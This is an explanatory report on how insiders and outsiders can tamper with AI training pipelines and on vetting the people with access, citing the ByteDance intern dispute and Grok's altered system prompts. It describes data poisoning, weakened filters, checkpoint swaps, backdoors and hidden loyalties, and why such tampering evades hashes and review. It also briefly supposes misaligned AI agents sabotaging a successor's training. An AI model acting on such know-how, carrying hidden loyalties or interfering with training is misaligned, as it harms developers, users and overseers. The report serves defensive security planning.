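# Certifying Trusted People to Protect AI Development from Tampering

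## How people can tamper with an AI model while it is being built

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights determine how the model behaves. A training process sets them automatically by running enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch.

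The AI development pipeline runs from collecting training text to releasing the finished model, and includes the people, code and machines involved. Tampering is a secret or unauthorised change to data, code, a training run or weights that alters the resulting model. Most users are unlikely to notice it because they see only the model's answers, not how it was built. Insiders are best placed to tamper with a model. They include anyone with legitimate access to the pipeline, including contractors and executives.

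### From raw text to a released model

For the first and larger phase of training, developers gather text and code from the public internet. Data engineers choose the sources and write filters to remove spam, junk and anything that looks malicious. Outsiders also have some influence over the data, because anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository can put text where a developer will collect it. Adding or altering training examples so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report addressed mainly to the US government, describes a subtler option, in which an insider leaves the training data alone and weakens the filter, either by swapping in a less accurate one or by corrupting the examples it learns from. The weakened filter then lets through poisoned data from outside.

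In pre-training, the model learns to predict text across a dataset that often runs to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Training engineers write the code and choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, while infrastructure staff run the machines. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what an honest record of a training run would have to cover: the version of the dataset and the rule for sampling from it, the training scripts, the software libraries, the settings, the random seeds and the driver versions of the chips. Someone could tamper with any of these. Much of this material comes from outside the company, so the maintainer of a little-known software package may have more influence over a run than anyone intended.

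A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a useful one through post-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. The model learns to imitate example conversations, and it learns what people prefer from ratings of its answers. Researchers, contractors and outside data vendors produce this data, and any of them can shift what the model learns to treat as a good answer. Developers also train on text that earlier models wrote, so a compromised model may pass its hidden traits on to the next one.

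Throughout both phases, the training code saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is an ordinary, though very large, file, and anyone who can write to the storage can replace it, perhaps with a model they trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. They worry about it more than about direct edits to the weights, because crude edits are noticeable. Setting weights to zero leaves a visible pattern of zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's prediction error jump, which engineers can detect by comparing it with the error logged at earlier checkpoints.

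At release, deployment staff copy a chosen checkpoint to the machines that answer users and add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives with each conversation. They could serve the wrong checkpoint or edit the instructions. Companies that build on someone else's model depend on all the earlier stages without having seen them. Tan and colleagues point out that claims about the data and code behind a downloaded model are rarely tied cryptographically to the file, and that public model libraries mix weights with code that can run as soon as someone loads the file.

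### Sabotage and subversion

Integrity means freedom from tampering, while confidentiality means safety from theft or disclosure. A spy who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model. A developer could keep all its secrets and still ship a corrupted model if an engineer added poisoned examples to a dataset they were allowed to open. Banerjee and Aarne think that integrity has had much less attention than confidentiality. They found no equivalent for tampering to the framework of threats and defences that the research organisation RAND has published for the theft of weights.

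They divide attacks on integrity by purpose. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage easier to catch because developers measure performance all the time and a drop shows up in the scores.

Tampering can subvert a model to different degrees. A model with a systematic political bias, such as one towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, will reveal it to anyone who asks enough political questions, although people will disagree about what counts as neutral. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as writing insecure code whenever the model detects a government project. Tests that don't include the trigger will not find it. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance a particular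 person's or group's interests across many situations. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would not need a trigger, because it would determine for itself when to act on that loyalty and when to behave normally.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable of sophisticated secret loyalties but might soon be. That estimate will go out of date sooner than the rest of their report, but the attacker's method need not change as models improve. The same poisoned data that crudely biases a weak model could give a stronger one something closer to a plan.

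### Why the change is hard to see

To tamper with ordinary software, an attacker has to add malicious lines to the source code, where a reviewer can read them and version-control records show which account added them and when. A learned model has no such lines to inspect, because training spreads the effect of an example over a great many weights. A reviewer cannot learn what the model will do by reading those weights one by one.

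The standard way to check whether a file has been altered is to compare hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the file changes. This works well on a finished model, but during training the weights should change at every step, so there is no correct hash to compare them with. Repeating the run and comparing the weights is not a simple remedy, because training does not normally repeat exactly.

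An attacker can also make tampering look like ordinary error. Every model writes some buggy code, so one that writes slightly more of it for certain customers looks like any other model. Checking the training data may not reveal the tampering either. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it how the attack worked.

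All this applies to data and weights. Developers can review training code like any other software, so the difficulty of understanding machine learning models does not excuse a poor review.

### Who could do it, and from where

Tampering with public pre-training data requires no inside access. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this planted a way around the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. But outsiders lack control, and cannot know whether their text will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it, or whether it will have the intended effect.

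Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes someone inside the company or at a supplier. But an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect, without giving figures, that developers check this data less strictly than data from the open internet, which has been developers' main concern. Some post-training datasets are public, however, and where a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders could use many accounts to draw bad answers out of the model and give them thumbs-up ratings.

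With executives and the users of stolen accounts in rows of their own, the main attackers in Banerjee and Aarne's account compare as follows.

| Attacker | Access at the start | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| State intelligence services | None, but the means to break in, recruit staff or corrupt a supplier | Diplomatic cost and retaliation if the victim traces the attack |
| Recruited or aggrieved staff | Legitimate permissions, and knowledge of where monitoring is thin | Prosecution, lawsuits, and the reach of one person's permissions |
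| Executives | Authority to override controls, with a business reason for almost any request | Internal reviews that they may be able to influence |
| Outsiders with a stolen account | Whatever the account's owner can do | The limits of that account |
| Misaligned AI agents (systems with goals their developers did not intend) | The permissions that developers give them for coding and research | Their own ability, and any safeguards around them |

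They rate states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. Terrorist groups would mostly try crude poisoning of public data. Ordinary criminals have less reason to tamper with models because they can earn more from ransomware. These ratings are judgements, since few cases are known. The categories also overlap, because a state can recruit an engineer as an insider.

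An intruder may need to do little inside a company to tamper with its model. The report opens with an imagined scenario from 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials, the keys and passwords that identify them to a system. Once inside, the officers work out what the data filters let through, then flood public code repositories with text that will pass. Every employee in the story is honest, and the intruders' key step inside the company is reading confidential information about the filters, which lets them compromise the integrity of the training data.

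Executives are difficult to include in a trust programme because they usually commission it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of concentrated power without accountability. The comparison is loose, since none of those frauds involved an AI model, but a security team in AI development will likewise find it hard to refuse someone who can dismiss its members. Junior engineers pose a different problem because they have little authority but extensive hands-on access, and fewer people watch what they do.

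AI agents are a newer addition to such lists. They already do part of the coding at AI companies, and a misaligned one could try to pass on its goals by interfering with the training of its successor, which a background check can't prevent. Banerjee and Aarne treat such interference as a near-future danger.

### An intern at ByteDance

Public evidence about insiders who interfere with AI systems is thin, and much of it comes from the companies concerned. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. In October, after rumours had spread on social media, it announced the dismissal and said he had been "maliciously interfering" with a model training project (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance alleged that in June and July the intern had written and altered code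 to attack his team's research training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources (iFeng, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026). ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology (TechNode, 2024).

The intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing time and stopping their programs. He said that complaints to the team leader had not helped, so he used a program written by GPT to stop or stall that intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning". Five former colleagues signed a very different account the day the podcast appeared, and Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) presents both. The colleagues allege that the interference began in March 2024, affected two projects, and included changes that damaged training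 while the logs looked normal. They say they caught him on 30 July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that their statement is one-sided and that he had not publicly replied to it.

A Beijing court has treated the matter as a breach of contract. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, which relays a Bloomberg report. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported that ByteDance has appealed and the second hearing is pending. The company had also notified industry associations and his university. Tian says he lost access almost as soon as his colleagues found him out (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*).

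The only evidence for the extent of the damage is ByteDance's own statement. The company says that the episode affected only internal research, and that rumours of 8,000 disrupted processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

Tian says he stopped some jobs but altered no model, which would make this a failure of availability (keeping systems running) and not of integrity. His colleagues say it was sabotage and that it went on for more than four months among specialists whose experiments kept failing. If they are right, the case weakens the idea that sabotage is easy to catch. It may be easy to see that a run has gone wrong, but it is harder to establish that a person caused it, because bugs and faulty hardware produce similar symptoms. Neither account involves unusual access. Tian had interned at ByteDance since 2021, so any checks the company made when he arrived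 came about three years before the grievance it alleges.

### Grok's changed instructions

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it.

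In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and television. Users noticed within hours, and xAI published an explanation nearly two days after the change, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). The company said the change was unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the code review for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to those responsible. The phrase "rogue employee", in the May case, came from a reply by Grok itself that WSVN quoted, and is not evidence about xAI's staff.

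The claim that a person intervened has some independent support. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried Grok before the fix and inferred from its near-identical answers that someone had hard-coded them. The public has only xAI's account of the rest, including how the change got past review.

Operators write and edit a system prompt after training, so the two changes altered Grok's behaviour but not its weights. Grok was an easy case because the offending instruction was a sentence in plain English, its effect was obvious, and deleting it fixed the problem. Even so, internal review failed twice in three months, and users raised the alarm both times. A poisoned dataset is harder to fix because there is no single sentence to delete. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the two kinds of access can also be combined, since a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger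 for a backdoor already in the weights.

### Trusting the person, checking the product

To gain confidence that a model hasn't been tampered with, a developer can check both the people who build it and the model itself. Vetting people means investigating their identity, history, contacts and vulnerabilities before granting them access, and the developer can repeat those checks for as long as they have it. To check the model, the developer can record where the data came from, check the training run, sign the checkpoints and test the finished model.

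Vetting and technical checks have different gaps. Vetting does nothing against a poisoned web page or an intruder who has logged in as an honest engineer. Technical checks can show that a file is the one the developer approved, but Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor. A file's hash will still match if someone poisoned the file before the hash was computed. The people who write the checks, run them and decide what to do when one fails are also insiders.

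## Deciding whom to vet, and vetting them

A background check costs money, takes time and intrudes on someone's private life, so a developer should first work out who could tamper with its models. Before investigating anyone, it should list the people and accounts with enough access to do so, remove the access nobody needs, and grade the remaining positions by the damage their holders could do.

### Listing access and cutting it

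The list of people to vet should cover everyone who can change training data, training code, weights or release settings. The developer has to compile it from the permissions on each system, because an organisation chart is a poor guide to who can write to the dataset storage, merge code into the training repository, overwrite a checkpoint or edit the instructions of a live model. A list limited to people who can change the weights would have left out whoever changed Grok's system prompt in 2025.

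The list should also include data vendors, contractors and cloud administrators who aren't employees, as well as automated accounts that run jobs and AI agents that write code. For each automated account, the developer should also record who can log in as it or change the program it runs, because one account may give a dozen engineers the same power. Administrators who can grant permissions need an entry even if they never touch a model, since they could grant themselves any permission. Some read access matters too, such as access to the details of the data filters, which the intruders exploited in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario.

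Next, the developer should remove any permission that nobody can link to specific work. If someone needs access only occasionally, the developer can grant it for a day and let it lapse. This work is tedious, but simple arithmetic shows how useful it is.

Suppose 200 people can alter a model, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal. The chance that all 200 are loyal is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so there is an 18% chance that at least one is disloyal. If only 20 people have access, that chance falls to about 2%. To get the same result with all 200, the developer's vetting would have to cut each person's chance of disloyalty tenfold, to 0.01%. When the risks are small, the chance of at least one disloyal person is roughly the number of people multiplied by the risk per person, so dividing either by ten has about the same effect.

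The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. But the developer can confirm that it has cut access by rechecking the permissions, while it has no comparable way to confirm that vetting has made its staff ten times more loyal.

The real gain from cutting access from 200 people to 20 is probably less than tenfold. A foreign intelligence service doesn't pick its recruits at random, and with 20 targets instead of 200, it can put ten times as much effort into each. The other 180 people still work for the company and may be able to borrow a colleague's account. A very small team also has fewer people who know the code well enough to notice a bad change. Even so, it is hard to think of an improvement in vetting that would help as much.

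### Grading positions before people

US federal agencies rate the risk and sensitivity of a position before they investigate the person who will fill it. Under the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they do this with a common tool called the Position Designation System. Officials assess the position's duties and the harm that misconduct in it could do, and the result determines how deep the investigation goes. Everyone in the same position gets the same check, which makes it harder to use vetting against a disliked colleague.

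The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 and named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, has written a detailed adaptation for AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the developer's most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. The document is a preliminary draft. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

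| Tier | Background checks | Main obligations | Repeat screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As SenL-1 | More often as the tier rises |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | More often as the tier rises |
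| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and referees | Also notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval | More often as the tier rises |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | As SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Thiergart and colleagues call the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully access. It screens people again when they move to a higher tier or when monitoring turns up a warning sign, and it reviews each position's level every year. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times.

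The rescreening intervals vary oddly little with access. A custodian of weights is rescreened only five months sooner than an employee with ordinary access. Both intervals are far shorter than the government's. In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the US defence agency that vets contractors, ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' cleared staff. They now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. The government can wait that long because it runs automated record checks in between. A private company sees fewer of those records, which may be why the task force wants it to rescreen so often.

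Giving everyone the full form is also debatable. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, deals mainly with foreign staff. It proposes tying the depth of vetting more closely to a person's access. Most employees would have only their legal status checked and their names searched on official watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for cyber or weapons-related abilities, would face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

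For a developer worried about tampering, the steeper gradient seems the better choice. A thousand disclosure forms listing debts, relatives abroad and past troubles would be very useful to an intelligence service looking for someone to pressure. Hackers took millions of such records from the US government's personnel office in a breach disclosed in 2015.

Both schemes put the people who handle weights at the top, which makes sense if the main fear is theft. The risk of tampering depends on what a person can change, and an engineer who can loosen a data filter may never open a file of weights. Thiergart and colleagues count training inputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could poison them. By that reasoning, the person who approves a vendor's post-training data may need the same tier as a weight custodian.

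### What the checks consist of

The first step is to confirm the person's identity, because every later search depends on it. A company that hires after a few video calls may never have met the person, and the clean criminal record it finds could belong to someone else. NIST, the US standards body, sets three levels of assurance for identity proofing in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4). At the strictest level, a trained agent meets the applicant in person, examines the identity documents and collects a biometric such as a fingerprint. It is reasonable to require this of anyone who will have write access to model weights or hold the keys that sign them.

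The next checks cover employment history, qualifications and criminal records. The investigator should find a past employer's contact details independently, since a fraudulent applicant can supply a friend's phone number. Some checks will fail for innocent reasons, such as a former employer having closed. The UK Government's *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014), which covers civil servants, armed forces, temporary staff and contractors, requires an organisation that cannot complete the checks to manage the risk and record the details for audit. An AI developer could copy this rule. Without it, an urgent project can bring in an unvetted contractor whom nobody later remembers to check.

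Checks of this kind can expose a false history, but they reveal little about whether someone is under pressure. To assess that, investigators look at foreign contacts and finances. The obvious model is the US government's adjudicative guidelines, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4). The guidelines have 13 headings, including foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, criminal conduct and misuse of information technology. Under each, they list facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Debt counts against an applicant, for example, but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off. The person who decides then weighs the whole record, so one bad fact does not necessarily disqualify an applicant.

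Just Security recommends that labs adapt SEAD-4 for their most sensitive roles, backed by a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. They will have to change it quite heavily. Its headings include psychological conditions and alcohol, and employment law limits what private employers can ask about either. SEAD-4 was also written mainly to protect classified information. None of its headings deals specifically with a grievance against one's own team, the motive ByteDance alleged in its intern's case.

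The hiring manager is a bad choice to decide whether to approve a candidate, because that person wants the post filled. A security officer who reports to the chief executive is a bad choice when the candidate is the chief executive. A director or an outside adjudicator could decide the cases of senior people. A useful approval lists the actions the person may perform, such as approving changes to the post-training dataset, and the date it lapses, and it is the fullest certification a private company can offer.

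New staff often need to start before the checks finish. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access if the company adds compensating controls. A new engineer could, for instance, work on copies of the data until the approval arrives.

### Certificates and clearances

The word "certified" can mislead here, because most professional certificates test competence, whereas a clearance records a judgement that someone can be trusted with access. The CISSP, a widely held qualification in information security, shows that its holder has passed an examination and has some years of experience. A skilled saboteur would easily pass that examination. Competence still matters to integrity, since an honest engineer who misconfigures a storage system can let an intruder overwrite a checkpoint, but it needs a separate test.

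An AI developer cannot get clearances for its training team just by applying. RAND explains that a US applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. Most work on a commercial model involves neither. The US government decides separately whether someone is suitable for a "public trust" position, in which misconduct could harm government operations or public confidence. This suitability decision is closer to what an AI company needs, because it concerns the harm a person could do in the job, whether or not the job involves classified information. But government agencies make that decision too, when hiring for their own posts.

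Researchers have proposed clearances for AI companies, but for another purpose. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests clearing some already vetted staff so that the government can share threat intelligence with them. Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for the same reason. The paper notes that Google already handles classified data but that newer labs may lack the facilities to do so. It also outlines an industry-run scheme for certifying companies rather than people. A developer would register its model and assess itself, an outside auditor would check the assessment, and a committee would review the result before the certificate went on a public register.

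Passing an examination is not grounds for access to training data or weights under any of these schemes. A SenL level does reflect trustworthiness, but the employer alone decides it, and another company has no particular reason to accept it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification of secure buildings gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The same doubt seems at least as strong for people, because an auditor cannot measure them against a construction standard.

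### The government's offer of help

Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt that the tiers are enough against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft in June, and its revised rule on *Personnel Screening* describes two routes that the task force is still developing. The first is a formal partnership in which government agencies would use their existing powers to investigate and judge the company's staff. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, though it would need the government's participation and perhaps a new law. The second is the SenL framework, which a company can run alone, though it would work much better if the government shared information.

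The United States took a step towards such help in the same month. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. That wording does not commit any agency to vetting anyone, and the memorandum gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

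The deadline fell on 3 October 2026. It is unclear how far the offer of vetting help has progressed since then, so a developer should ask the agencies before building a programme around the offer. The government has its own reason to follow through, because Trump also told agencies in the memorandum to ensure that no company or adversary could materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without federal knowledge and approval.

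Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* makes a more ambitious proposal for a national programme to protect AI systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, with personnel security as one of its main tasks. Mitch and colleagues are less enthusiastic about voluntary arrangements like NSPM-11's. They count access to government vetting programmes as a useful form of cooperation, but rate the voluntary approach low on overall security because each company can decide whether to take part.

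Government investigators can search records closed to private employers, and a chief executive can't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. But government vetting also gives the government a say over who can change the models. An official who wanted a model with a secret loyalty could use that power to remove people who might object. A developer can reduce this danger by treating the agency's finding as advice and making the decision itself, but it then still has the problem of judging its own executives.

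### What a candidate has a right to see

Most leading US labs have their headquarters in California, where employment law complicates a serious background check. Just Security explains that the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report for employment purposes. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation, and let them request a copy of the report.

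The candidate's right to a copy of the report causes the most trouble. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". If the report says that a candidate's former supervisor has links to an intelligence service, giving the candidate a copy might warn the service.

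Just Security suggests two remedies. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, which is one reason to want the help mentioned in NSPM-11. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Both remedies make errors harder to catch, which the article doesn't mention. Investigators sometimes confuse names, especially when transliterating them from another script, and a candidate who never sees the report cannot point out that it describes somebody else. A company that receives only "not recommended" cannot check for the mistake either. The right to appeal to a cleared reviewer who can see the file would help, and a developer negotiating with an agency should ask for that right.

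A company that does the research in-house must still follow state privacy and automated-decision rules. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether the monitoring they want after hiring is feasible in California or in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. A developer with offices in several states may need a different programme in each.

### Export rules and technology control plans

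US export rules separately govern what foreign staff may see. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, called a "deemed export." The term "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and refugees as well as citizens.

Companies that make chips, aircraft and weapons have dealt with this for decades through technology control plans, written procedures that set who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends such a plan for every frontier lab with foreign staff who might reach controlled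 information.

A chip company can list its controlled files and log who opens them. An AI lab has a harder job, because a powerful internal model can generate controlled information that isn't in any existing file. For example, an engineer testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive such information in the model's answer. Just Security therefore recommends logging both what employees type into internal models and the models' responses.

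For screening, the article points to ITAR section 126.18, a provision of the US arms-export rules that does not bar access on the basis of nationality alone. For certain transfers, an organisation must either rely on a clearance from the host government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Such contacts include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

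If a role does involve access to controlled material, the company may need a licence for the employee, and must keep them away from the work until the licence is granted. BIS can make approval conditional on the safeguards in the plan. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals altogether. Since a lab can't always predict which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, Just Security expects that labs may have to exclude some employees from weapons-related testing but could still let them do other work with the models.

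These measures protect confidentiality by controlling who may receive information. To catch tampering, a developer must extend the technology control plan's access tiers and logs to cover changes to data, code and weights. Deemed-export rules also don't apply to a disloyal US citizen. The long history of technology control plans shows that companies can operate them, but Just Security gives no evidence of how many disloyal employees they have stopped.

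### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government briefly went much further. According to Just Security, BIS told Anthropic on 12 June that it would need a licence to provide two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any destination or to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off access for its own employees who were foreign persons. After about two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began to restore access.

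The withdrawal covered only those models, so the government could send a similar letter to any lab about a future one. Just Security also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept that idea out of an executive order in June. The letter came only a week after NSPM-11 offered help with vetting, so companies received two quite different signals.

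A developer can prepare for another such order when it makes its access list. If the list records who counts as a foreign person under export rules, the company can comply without guessing and can see beforehand which safeguards would lose their operators. For example, if two of the three people who can approve a new checkpoint are foreign nationals, a sudden order would leave the third to approve checkpoints alone, making tampering easier even though the order was meant to improve security.

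### Nationality or individual conduct

There is a serious case for restricting foreign nationals. A foreign state can pressure its citizens through relatives living there. A company in San Francisco may have no reliable way to check court or employment records in China, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens. A nationality rule is easy to apply and leaves no room for a persuasive manager to argue for an exception. If one successful act of tampering could corrupt a model that millions of people use, a cautious developer might accept some unfairness to reduce that risk.

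Just Security argues for judging each person's contacts and conduct, mainly because US labs depend on foreign talent. It cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where researchers at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had studied. About 38% had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. China is also recruiting, and Just Security expects exclusion to push people there.

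These numbers show that foreign researchers matter a great deal to American AI, but they don't show how many people a ban would affect. Many of the 70% will be citizens or permanent residents by now, so they are not foreign persons. Some are presumably Americans who studied abroad. The conference figures describe published researchers, a different group from the people with write access at a company, and the labs don't publish their own figures. The article also doesn't estimate how many researchers would leave.

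The earlier arithmetic can show what a ban could achieve. Suppose that 60 of the 200 people with access are foreign nationals, and make an assumption that favours the ban: each of them is five times as likely as a colleague to be disloyal, at 0.5% against 0.1%. The chance of at least one disloyal person is then about 36%. Removing all 60 lowers it to about 13%. Limiting access to 20 people with the same mix of nationalities instead lowers it to about 4%, and nobody has to leave the company. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that a developer considering a ban should first ask why so many people can change the model.

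The choice is harder once the group is that small. On the same assumptions, removing the six foreign nationals from the group of 20 would reduce the risk from about 4% to 1.4%. That gain is real, but it depends on an assumption about foreigners as a class, and looking closely at the six individuals might achieve much of it. Removing them would also probably mean losing some of the people who understand the training system best.

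Judging conduct is also less neutral than it sounds. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and flies home every New Year meets two of the four criteria for "substantive contacts": continuing contact with Chinese nationals and regular travel to China. If applied mechanically, that test would exclude nearly the same people as a ban, but would take longer and be more intrusive. The results would differ only if someone considered the nature of the contacts, such as whether a relative works for the state and whether the employee reported the contact or hid it.

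For most roles, assessing people individually is better than restricting access by nationality, provided the company pays for proper adjudication. The case for restriction is strongest for the few people who could alter weights or approve a release, because a company often cannot complete the check on someone with a long history abroad. But the developer can withhold access from these people because the check is incomplete, whatever their nationality. An American who spent the past ten years in Shanghai would then be refused just like a Chinese colleague with the same history, while a Chinese colleague who has lived in California since the age of 18 might pass.

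## How well vetting and monitoring find a disloyal insider

Very few employees set out to harm their employer, so those who do are hard to find. Even a good check for something this rare will flag mostly innocent people. The proportion of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people in the group who are disloyal.

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are disloyal, and runs a check that catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 disloyal people and about 100 loyal ones, so only about one in 63 of the people flagged is disloyal. If the results for the two disloyal people are independent, the check has a 64% chance of catching both (0.8 × 0.8) and a 36% chance of missing at least one.

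A pass still lowers the chance that a randomly chosen employee is disloyal from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700, nearly a fivefold reduction. To match the effect of cutting access from 200 people to 20, vetting would need a tenfold reduction, which means catching a little over 90% of disloyal people.

Checking fewer people is a better way to reduce false alarms than checking the flagged people again. In a group of 20, the company should expect one false alarm, and it would have the resources to investigate that person thoroughly and fairly. A second check of the people flagged, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the false alarms from about 100 to about five. But it would also give a disloyal person a second chance to pass, raising the chance of missing at least one disloyal person from 36% to 59%.

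These sums assume that somebody knows how accurate the check is. For most vetting methods, nobody does.

### What the polygraph study found

The polygraph, or lie detector, is a partial exception, because researchers have tested it for decades. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated the expected results of testing a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy. Examiners can raise or lower the threshold for judging someone deceptive, so the council gave results for two thresholds.

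| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the first setting, one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the second, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. Declaring all 10,000 people loyal without testing anyone would be correct for 99.9% of them, so high overall accuracy is little evidence that a test can find spies.

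The council thought real screening could not achieve an accuracy index of 0.90. All 57 studies behind its estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Experimenters in a mock crime know who is lying, but the participants have little at stake and know exactly which act they are lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, so an honest engineer asked whether she has ever revealed confidential information may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy may also know how to control the responses the machine measures. The council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react as liars do, which should concern a company that already suspects its foreign staff.

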